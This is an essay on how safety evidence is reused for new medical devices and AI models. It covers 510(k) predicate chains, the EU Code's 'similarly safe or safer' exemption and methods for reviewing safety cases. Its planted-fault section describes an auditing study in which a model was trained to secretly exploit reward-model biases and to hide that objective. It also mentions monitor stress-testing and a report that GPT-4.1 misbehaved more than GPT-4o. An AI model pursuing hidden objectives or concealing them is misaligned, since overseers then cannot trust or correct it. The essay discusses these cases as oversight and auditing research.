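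Within the 510(k) process, a device's risk of recall seems to depend partly on the choice of predicate. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 35,176 devices, 11.4% of which had been recalled. If a device's predicates had three or more ongoing recalls, its own chance of recall was 9.3 percentage points higher than if they had none (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8). Only 0.8% of devices had such predicates, so even if the predicates caused the whole increase, banning them would have prevented the recall of only about 26 of the 4,007 recalled devices. Devices whose newest predicate was older also had slightly fewer recalls, perhaps because there had been more time to discover faults in the predicate.

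The link is much stronger for the most serious recalls. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) reports that devices descended from a predicate with such a recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have one themselves (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). Inherited design flaws would explain this, but so would differences between kinds of device. Almost any fault is serious in a device that keeps a patient alive, and matching may not have completely removed this difference.

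Both studies are about recalls, not injuries, and a recall's grade can be a poor measure of the harm done. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DePuy ASR 300 Acetabular Implant, 62 mm* (2010) places the recall of a DePuy ASR hip socket in the middle grade, so a study that counted only the most serious grade would leave it out.

### AI devices in the same chains

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that the FDA has cleared 1,357 AI-enabled devices, over three-quarters of them for radiology. Most are narrow tools, such as software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, and have little in common with a frontier model. But they show what happens when regulators use a rule written for hardware to judge whether two pieces of software are alike.

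Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger looked at AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023). More than a third of the devices had an immediate predecessor with no AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed between a device and its immediate predecessor. However, they found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself.

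Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%). That is lower than the rate for 510(k) devices in general, but many of the AI devices were new and had had less time to fail. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the usual share. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

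A newer study makes this last finding look less certain. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found recalls for 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but the gap narrowed a lot after adjustment for other characteristics. For a typical device with no earlier safety reports, the estimated chance of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty (1.6–16.8% and 1.2–12.7%) overlap almost entirely. The two studies also used the same FDA list, so they aren't independent. Clinical testing probably makes a difference, but the recall data can't yet show how much it helps.

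### "Similarly safe or safer" AI models

Appendix 2 of the European Commission's Code of Practice has a rule like this for general-purpose AI models. A company applies it to one risk at a time, so a new model can count as similar for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

The company begins by choosing a *safe reference model*, which has to meet three conditions:

- The company has completed a full risk assessment of the model, found the risk acceptable and sent the EU's AI Office a Model Report. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 meets this condition automatically.
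- The company knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. It can take this for granted with its own models. It can do the same with another developer's model if it has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
- There is no other good reason to believe that the model's risk is unacceptable.

The company then compares the new model with the reference. The new model is "similarly safe or safer" if it passes three tests:

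- **Scenarios:** the company has looked for risks and does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause this kind of harm.
- **Scores:** the new model scores no higher than the reference on any of the relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company can disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- **Differences:** the company knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other good reason to think the risk has increased.

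If the company is unsure about the scores, the differences or its knowledge of the reference, it must leave a wide enough safety margin. A model that passes is exempt from several duties.

| Duty | Usual rule | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation before release | Required unless the company searches and finds no qualified evaluator | Not required for that risk |
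| Access for independent evaluators after release | Required | Not required for that risk |
| Updated Model Report every six months | Required for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if the model passes for every identified risk |
| Public summary of the Model Report | Required where necessary to assess or reduce the risks | Not required |
| Public summary of the company's Framework | Required where necessary to assess or reduce the risks | Not required if all of the company's models pass |

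The company still has to identify and analyze the risks, run its own evaluations, decide whether the risks are acceptable and write a Model Report. Under Measure 7.3, it must justify the comparison in that report by explaining how the reference model meets its conditions and how the new model passes its tests. This makes the exemption much narrower than 510(k) clearance, where the comparison usually replaces separate evidence of safety.

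But most of what the company can drop is scrutiny by outsiders, who are most likely to notice that two models are less alike than their developer thinks. The AI Office receives the justification, but the public may never see it, so the office may be the only outsider able to find out if the comparison is wrong.

Companies can at least start chains under the Code too. Models released before July 2025 can serve as references even if nobody fully assessed them, as medical devices sold before 1976 can. It is less clear whether a model that used the exemption can become a reference for the next one. The reference must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process", and the AI Office could reasonably decide that a model excused from independent evaluation has not done so, which would keep chains short. If the office decides otherwise, small, permitted increases in capability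 could add up from model to model, as in predicate creep.

The Code deals better than the 510(k) definition with a reference that turns out to be unsafe. If a model loses its status as a safe reference, the company has six months to find another reference for the models that relied on it or to complete everything the company had skipped for them. The 510(k) definition places no equivalent duty on the maker of a medical device when the device's predicate fails.

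The test of scores also rules out most new frontier models, since they usually outscore their predecessors. The exemption is more useful for cheaper versions, minor updates and models that a company deliberately makes less capable in a dangerous area. A company might try to use it for a stronger model when that model and the earlier one both score near the top of an old benchmark, as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did on Irregular's easier tests. But the Code requires benchmarks that are at least state of the art, and a benchmark that can no longer separate two such different models probably doesn't meet that requirement.

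### The same scores with new tools

Suppose a company has fully assessed a chatbot called Alpha, and independent evaluators have tested how much it could help with cyberattacks. The company now wants to release Beta. On a benchmark of hacking questions, Alpha scores 61% and Beta 60%. Beta also comes with new tools, so it can run programs, browse the web and log in to a customer's servers. The company has to decide whether Beta is similarly safe for cyberattack risk. (Both models and their scores are invented.)

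Beta passes the test of scores but should fail the test of differences. The Code lists "affordances" among the characteristics to compare, and elsewhere gives access to tools as an example of an affordance that can be a source of risk. The company knows about Beta's tools, and they could clearly make an attack easier. A careful team would probably have stopped earlier, at the test of scenarios, because Alpha could explain to an attacker how to break into a network, while Beta could carry out some of the steps.

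The company could still miss this without being dishonest. The people who write the comparison may work with the model's weights and training data, while a product team adds the tools. If the weights have barely changed, the first team may report no important differences. The Code's glossary guards against this by counting the same model with different tools as different versions, and by making the comparison about a single version. Beta without tools might therefore qualify even though Beta with tools doesn't. If the company adds tools after release that materially change what Beta can do, it has to reassess the model and update the report before customers get the tools.

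The wording of the test leaves another loophole, because the company has to consider only known differences whose effects it could reasonably foresee. A team that has never tried Beta with its tools has no results to consider. Not having tested might have been a fair excuse in 2023, but it is a weak one now that experiments have repeatedly found models behaving less safely when they can use tools.

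The benchmark scores might also have revealed the problem. The benchmarks must follow the Code's general rules on evaluation, which call for testing a model with the same kinds of tools it will have in use. With its tools, Beta might score 75%, which would be enough to show the problem. But a team could easily read "light-weight" as permission to run a quick set of questions without tools. And if the questions only test knowledge about hacking, tools might not raise the score much.

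If no one notices the difference, Beta reaches customers with no independent test of its hacking abilities, and coverage could fall sharply, as in the coding agent example. The AI Office could still catch the mistake by asking which tools Beta had when the company ran the benchmark.

### When a changed model counts as new

Outside the Code, the developer often decides whether a change is big enough to need a new assessment. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a report, including a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law leaves the threshold for "substantially" to the developer, which must describe in its framework how it decides. Outsiders can check whether a developer followed its own definition, but a developer with a lax definition can release many changes without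 a new report.

Company policies use different triggers for a new assessment. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, called for a comprehensive assessment when a model's performance on risk-related tests implied at least four times the *effective compute* of the last model assessed, or when six months' worth of further training and other improvements had accumulated. Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. Such a rule is easy to check, but new tools could make a model more dangerous without any extra training. Six months is also longer than AISI's estimated doubling time for cyber abilities.

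Version 2 of OpenAI's framework relies more on judgment. It covers new frontier models and significant changes in how the company deploys an existing one, such as major new features, if those changes mean the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. This should cover Beta's tools, as long as someone at the company asks whether the old report still applies. xAI's June 2026 framework relies mostly on a yearly schedule, since tests between the yearly assessments are optional.

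How a company classifies a model can determine whether it publishes a safety report. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it advertised large improvements over GPT-4o in coding and following instructions but published no system card, the safety report that usually accompanied its major models. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model. Critics replied that better performance made a safety report more important.

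A month later, Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems team, gave a fuller defense, saying that GPT-4.1 did about as well as GPT-4o on standard safety tests, introduced no new ways of interacting with the model, and was not more capable than o3, which OpenAI had already assessed. This argument is close to the reasoning in Appendix 2, which didn't exist yet, and it is reasonable. If o3 was acceptable and GPT-4.1 was weaker in every dangerous area, a full new assessment might not have revealed much.

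But the argument used GPT-4o as the reference for safe behavior and o3 as the reference for capability, so neither comparison covered the whole model. Everhart and colleagues found that medical devices citing more predicates had somewhat more recalls. One possible reason is that a new combination can have problems that none of its predecessors had. Outside researchers soon reported that GPT-4.1 was more prone than GPT-4o to some kinds of misbehavior, including after further training on insecure code. Similar scores on OpenAI's standard tests had therefore not established that the two models behaved alike, although the results don't show that GPT-4.1 posed a catastrophic risk, the kind OpenAI's framework mainly covers.

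Because GPT-4.1 came out before July 2025, it meets the Code's first condition for a safe reference model. OpenAI could cite it for a later model without having completed the Code's full assessment of GPT-4.1, provided the company had no other good reason to think GPT-4.1's risks were unacceptable. But few new models would score low enough to qualify.

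## How reviewers can check coverage

Outside researchers could compare GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o because both were available to use. Reviewers often have much less access. A member of the public may have only a company's published report, an auditor may also have the files behind it, and a few evaluators can now test unreleased models inside the companies. More access lets a reviewer find more kinds of fault, but it makes sense to start with the checks that need only the report, because they take little effort and help reviewers decide where to look next.

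### From the document alone

A reviewer can start by replacing the system's name with another system's and checking which sentences are still true. Suppose a report on GPT-6 Astra contains the claims that OpenAI tested the model with state-of-the-art methods and that the model compromised the Zero Energy network in every completed run. If the reviewer substitutes GPT-5.6 Sol, the first claim may well remain true but the second becomes false, so a reader learns something about Astra only from the second.

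The reviewer then looks at where the interchangeable sentences are. A company may sensibly use the same procedure to approve every release, so a description of that procedure should still hold after the swap. But if the whole analysis of a hazard still holds, the company probably hasn't analyzed that hazard for this model. G42's biological threshold is even less specific, since it would fit any company and, with one phrase changed, another hazard.

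This test catches text pasted in without thought about the system, but it misses statements that are specific and wrong. The Nimrod safety case would have passed because it described fire suppression in a particular part of the aircraft. Invented test results would pass too. The test is supported only by individual cases like these, which are weaker evidence than a trial with many documents would be.

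Next, the reviewer can compare the text with templates the developer may have used. For a frontier safety framework, these include the Code of Practice, METR's example framework, and METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a basic draft for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable. METR warns that many details in the draft are examples or placeholders. A developer that has kept them all probably hasn't adapted the draft to its own models.

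Software can highlight matching passages, but a person has to decide which ones matter. Legal definitions should match, and shared lists of possible methods matter little. If two companies have the same threshold or hazard description, they should be able to explain why it suits both models. Reviewers should also check what the company removed. In the comparison of xAI's June framework with the Code, the removals were more revealing than the matches. Reviewers also need a few well-regarded documents for comparison, so they can tell whether a 40% match is unusual.

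Text comparison will miss a template that a language model has reworded. Researchers have also used language models to fill in safety case templates. The resulting arguments can have the right structure but lack important links between their claims and the evidence.

The last check at this level is for thresholds that no result could cross. For each threshold, the reviewer tries to write down a test result that would cross it and what the company would then have to do. This may be impossible because the company used a word such as "severe" without saying how to measure it. The limit may also be a number that models almost never reach, as xAI's old limit on lying would be with the newer grading, or the company may have reserved the right to go ahead whatever the result.

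Reviewers can use this exercise to find empty thresholds, but not badly chosen ones. For example, xAI's August limit on lying would have passed easily. If a company keeps its thresholds confidential, reviewers can only report that they can't do the check from the public text.

### With the supporting files

Large safety cases can wear reviewers out before they get to the substance. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers have to find the argument in all this material, and they may comment mainly on its presentation. Safety case writers can make this worse by assuming that reviewers know the system as well as its developers do.

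Tim Kelly, who warned about safety cases becoming routine, proposed a review in four stages. The reviewer identifies the argument, checks its form, checks that enough of it is written down to assess, and then tries to defeat it. A reviewer short of time might never reach the last stage, where most failures of coverage would be found, so the four steps below start with the substance of the argument.

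**Reviewers can list hazards before reading the safety document.** They start with a plain description of what the system can do, which tools it has, and who will use it, then list ways it could cause harm. Any hazard on a reviewer's list but not in the document needs an explanation. This works best when several people write their lists separately, including someone who works with the system every day. The Nimrod's ground crews, for example, knew how often its fuel couplings leaked.

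The order matters because a tidy list of hazards makes it harder to think of hazards outside its categories. A fresh list would probably have included the damaging actions in the coding agent example.

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) gives a related example of bad reasoning, in which an author claims to have identified all the credible hazards because there is no evidence of any others, but doesn't describe any search for them. Writing an independent list of hazards is a small search of that kind. It will miss any hazard that no reviewer thinks of, and reviewers from the same profession may all overlook the same one.

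Outside reviewers can find possibilities that a risk report misses, as METR (2026) did with Anthropic's February 2026 report. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR pointed out that the argument missed how the danger could arise earlier, if AI greatly accelerated AI research before fully automating it.

**Reviewers can trace each hazard to evidence about this system.** For every claim, they find the original result and check which version of the model it came from, which tools and prompts the evaluators used, and whether the safeguards were on. They also have to check whether the result supports the claim. Greenwell and colleagues found a safety case for European airspace that gave four premises for the claim that the design of flight crew training was valid, only one of which was relevant. The others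 established that the developers had specified various parts of the training, which doesn't show that the training was good. Template users can easily make this mistake because confirming that a plan exists takes much less work than showing that it works.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and by tracing that evidence METR found that the summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the survey was weak evidence in any case, because it had few respondents, coarse answer options and badly framed questions. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but judged the evidence in the report inadequate. A reviewer would have trouble recording both judgments on a form that allowed only "pass" or "fail".

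According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR used both the public report and material from an earlier review of a different Anthropic report. That material included five passages left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

When there are too many claims to trace them all, the reviewer can pick some at random, so that the company can't predict which ones to prepare. If a tenth of the claims lack support, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). Sampling is good at detecting widespread carelessness but bad at finding a single false claim. If one of 400 claims is false, a sample of 20 will miss it 95% of the time.

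**The reviewer lists every difference from the earlier system,** then records how each one affects each claim the company wants to reuse. The table shows this for Beta, the imaginary successor to the chatbot Alpha.

| Change since Alpha | Claim: it can't help an amateur break into a network | Claim: it refuses harmful requests | Claim: the company can withdraw it quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can run programs and browse the web | Retest with these tools | Retest, scoring its actions as well as its words | Probably unaffected |
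| Can log in to customers' servers | Retest, and add the hazard of damaging a server | Retest with real permissions | Rehearse again, with tasks in progress |
| Available in ten more languages | Probably unaffected | Retest in those languages | Unaffected |
| Six more months of training | Retest | Retest | Unaffected |

The people who trained the model and the people who built the product should both contribute to the list, because each group may not know what the other changed. The experiments on tools and languages are good evidence that some of these changes matter. A blank cell shows that nobody has considered whether the change matters. But the list can include only known differences. Further training might give Beta an ability that only testing would reveal.

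**The reviewer logs every defeater, or serious objection.** Each entry records the objection, the claim it affects, the answer, and the evidence for the answer. Yu and colleagues describe two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false, for instance that Beta broke into a network in another test. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, for instance that evaluators tested Beta without its tools. Undercutting defeaters are especially common in reused arguments, because the old evidence may be accurate but no longer relevant.

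A log works only if someone has to act on it. The Nimrod's contractors left hazards marked "Open", and the project still went ahead. Before release, a named person should either resolve each objection or sign a statement accepting the risk. The log itself is also worth reusing, because the next reviewer can see which answers depended on facts about the old model. A company could still fill the log with easy objections, so outsiders should be able to add their own.

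### Planted faults

In a planted-fault test, someone outside the review team adds known faults and counts how many the reviewers find. To test the reviewers, the organizer can put faults into a copy of the safety document, for example by deleting a hazard, substituting last year's test score, or describing a safeguard the product doesn't have. To test an evaluation, developers can train a copy of a model to misbehave in a known way. The organizer has to keep a secret record of the changes and make sure nobody later mistakes the altered copy for the real one.

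Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this kind with a language model, an auditing game described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model at Anthropic to pursue a hidden objective, to do whatever it believed would get a high score from *reward models*, the automatic graders that developers use in training. To create this objective, they first trained the model on made-up documents about the graders' supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't belong in the dish.

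They then trained the model to exploit some of the biases. The model also began to exploit others it had only read about, which suggests it had learned a general objective as well as particular habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three that had the model's weights and training data found it. They searched the training data, tried prompts that might draw the behavior out, and used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can more easily interpret. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

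This suggests that deeper access helps a lot, but the exercise had only one hidden objective and four teams, too few to estimate how often auditors succeed. The training data also contained documents describing the biases, which gave the first three teams something to find. If a model developed a bad objective by accident, its training data might contain no such documents. The teams also knew they were in a game, while an auditor doing a routine yearly review may not expect to find anything.

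Companies can also test their monitoring by checking whether it catches staged misbehavior. OpenAI said in an announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, that METR recently helped it stress-test its monitors and that the two have preliminarily agreed to another assessment.

A perfect score on a few planted faults proves less than people might expect. If a check misses a fraction m of faults, its chance of finding all n planted faults is (1 − m)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 0.05:

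m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Planted faults | Highest plausible miss rate if reviewers find all | Highest plausible miss rate if reviewers miss one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |

A team that finds all ten planted faults could therefore still be missing up to about a quarter of similar faults. That limit falls to 9.5% if the team finds all of 30 planted faults, and it takes 59 to bring it down to 5%.

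These figures hold only if the planted faults resemble real ones and finding one doesn't make it easier to find the next. Thirty versions of the same mistake count as closer to one fault than to thirty. Organizers can also plant only the faults they think of, and the others are probably harder to find, so the true miss rate may well be higher than the table suggests. They can reduce this problem by copying faults from real cases, such as a safeguard that exists only on paper or a test run without the product's tools.

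As with the refusal experiments, the result also doesn't show how much of the system's expected harm comes from faults of that kind.

### How accurate reviewers are

Greenwell and colleagues had two people independently look for bad reasoning in three real safety cases. In the case about flight crew training for a reduced vertical distance between aircraft, one reviewer flagged 15 fallacies and the other flagged 18. Together they found 29 different ones, so only four were on both lists.

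Even that overlap overstates how much the reviewers agreed. All four shared fallacies belonged to one category, irrelevant reasons for a claim, and nearly every fallacy in that category came from a single inference that the document repeats throughout. In the other categories, one reviewer found ten fallacies and the other found three, with none in common. Part of the difference on the repeated inference is harmless, because one reviewer flagged it a few times and then stopped. The rest is more worrying, because a company that hired only one reviewer would have received a very different list of problems depending on which one it chose.

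The overlap between two reviewers' lists can also help estimate how many flaws both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The first reviewer found 60% of the second's flaws, so it is reasonable to guess that they found about 60% of all the flaws, which would make 20 in total. Together the two reviewers found 16, so about four remain.

The same calculation for another of the three cases, a preliminary plan for managing the whole of European airspace, gives a similar result. One reviewer found ten fallacies and the other found eight, with four in common, which suggests a total of about 20, of which they had found 14. The real total could be higher, because some flaws are easier to see than others and both reviewers will tend to find the easy ones.

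Both reviewers noticed an important problem in the whole-airspace plan. The plan argued that each region was safe but did not consider what happens when a controller hands an aircraft to a neighboring region. The Nimrod's valve and hot-air duct were a similar case.

In the third case, about storing radioactive waste in Switzerland, one reviewer found no fallacies and the other found three, one of which they later agreed was sound reasoning. Reviewers can therefore mistake sound reasoning for a fallacy as well as miss real fallacies.

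Greenwell and colleagues used their findings to draw up a list of 33 fallacies for safety staff without training in logic. If an argument follows an accepted pattern, as one built from a template does, they advise checking that the author has filled in the pattern properly and hasn't left out evidence. They assumed that safety arguments don't contain deliberate deception, so the list isn't designed to catch fraud. The original study can't show that the list makes reviewers more accurate, though they planned controlled trials to test this. The study also had only two reviewers, who weren't experts on aircraft or radioactive waste.

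*Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) noted that expert reviewers are expensive and proposed automating part of their work. Language models have made this much more practical. Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into explicit rules and gave them to four models, which reviewed safety cases and similar documents from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found some real problems but also invented others and made comments too general to be useful, so Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary.

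Those models are now well out of date, and newer ones would probably write better reviews. The scoring method may be a more lasting problem. Yu and colleagues measured whether the reviews were coherent, useful and informative, but a review can be all of these and still miss the most important flaw. Planting faults and checking whether the reviews find them would be a more direct test.

*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) quotes a US Federal Aviation Administration roadmap, which suggests that software could automatically generate the documents for existing certification processes. Graydon and Lehman, who work at NASA, examined whether there was "any science behind the buzz". If one model writes the safety case and a similar model reviews it, both may miss the same problems, so it is especially important to test this arrangement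 with planted faults that people have chosen.

Models do worse when the task depends on judgment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a model, then used the scores to form 92 pairs in which one proposal was clearly better. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimated that another human researcher would do so 77% of the time. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and nearly all the models scored close enough to 50% that they might have been guessing.

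Being good at other work doesn't seem to help much. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general agent tests, but both scored near 50% here. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, partly because Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals were about different questions.

Reviewing a safety case differs from choosing between research proposals because many claims in a safety case are factual and a reviewer can look them up. Models may be quite good at tedious work, such as checking 400 references, and still be poor judges of whether a list of hazards is adequate. The 77% figure is how often experts agree with each other, which doesn't measure accuracy because they could all be wrong.

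In the study by Baig and colleagues, four researchers scored each set of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, they agreed on about 53% of comparisons. Afterward, agreement rose to 68% when counting only judgments the researchers felt strongly confident about. Both figures compare researchers from different pairs, so people giving in to their partners can't easily explain the rise. Some of the original disagreements arose because one person had misread a proposal. Safety reviewers could copy this procedure with little effort by working separately first and then comparing notes.

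### Who has access now

Until recently, most outside evaluators tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some risks, since a model can cause harm while its developer is using it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, and an outsider who sees only the finished model can't check, for example, whether the company monitors the model everywhere it runs.

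Both Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside assessors in since autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes, for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These are the terms for three of the teams:

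| Assessor | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company equipment and internal tools | Anthropic can't veto the conclusions but can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, covering training, evaluations and internal use | OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo can't freely publish what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, covering some models, alignment tests, transcripts and safety case documents | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

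*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes METR's working arrangements, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they include no veto.

The public may not see all the evidence behind an assessment. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing, so readers at least know that they can't check most of the reasoning. They have to trust METR's judgment of the hidden evidence, much of which METR acknowledged had several plausible interpretations.

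Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms that best suit the methods in this section. The team has safety case documents and many transcripts, so it can trace claims to evidence, and it can run some of its own tests on the models. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. The full version will go to the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee. But Transluce says its access isn't "employee-level", and OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends.

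Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think OpenAI has fallen well short of the "employee-like access" its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

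Conversations matter because employees often know what a document leaves out. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that nobody ran one of the tests in a safety case. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, allow it to publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement. The right offers real protection, but an employee worried about being identified might still stay quiet.

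An evaluator's independence also depends on how it is funded. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot beyond workspace, equipment and computing costs. Anthropic has also taken on the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. An evaluator with a partnership of that size has more to lose from a harsh report than one that takes no fee. Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no set standards for what evaluators can see and how they should report it.

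These arrangements are voluntary, but governments have some legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents from a developer. If the documents aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can request access to the model or its source code. The European Commission can also ask a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement began in August 2026. The office therefore has the legal power to use every method described here, including planted-fault tests, but it needs enough skilled people to run them.

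The US state of Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for a state. If auditors check only that a company followed its own framework, a company with vague thresholds will pass easily. Reuters reports that six large companies have also agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 under a voluntary accord with the White House.

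### Can companies copy the review as well?

Companies could treat every method in this section as a formality. A company could reuse last year's hazard list, log a few easy defeaters with ready-made answers, and mark the planted-fault test as completed. Most of the English hospital units that researchers observed didn't use a catheter checklist as intended, and AI auditors could misuse these methods in the same way.

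The objection holds for any review that only records whether someone carried out a step. It is weaker if the reviewer has to submit something that would be hard to produce without doing the work. A hazard list is more convincing if the reviewer files it with a third party before receiving the company's document. The report on a planted-fault test should list every planted fault and identify the ones the reviewers missed. If two people reviewed the document separately, both original lists should be available, with their disagreements left in.

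Someone could still fake all of this, but doing so consistently would take more effort than copying a paragraph, and an inspector could check by repeating part of the review. Regulators could also plant a few faults in reports, such as a missing hazard, without warning the auditors. They could then measure how often auditors sign off on the faulty reports, whatever the checklist looks like.

Testing reviewers on faults they don't know about would be expensive, and few people can do it well, so it makes sense to concentrate on the claims that matter most. For a minor update to a weak model, swapping in the new model's name and listing the differences may be enough. A company that wants to release a model based on an older model's safety case should have to show how its reviewers did on such a test.
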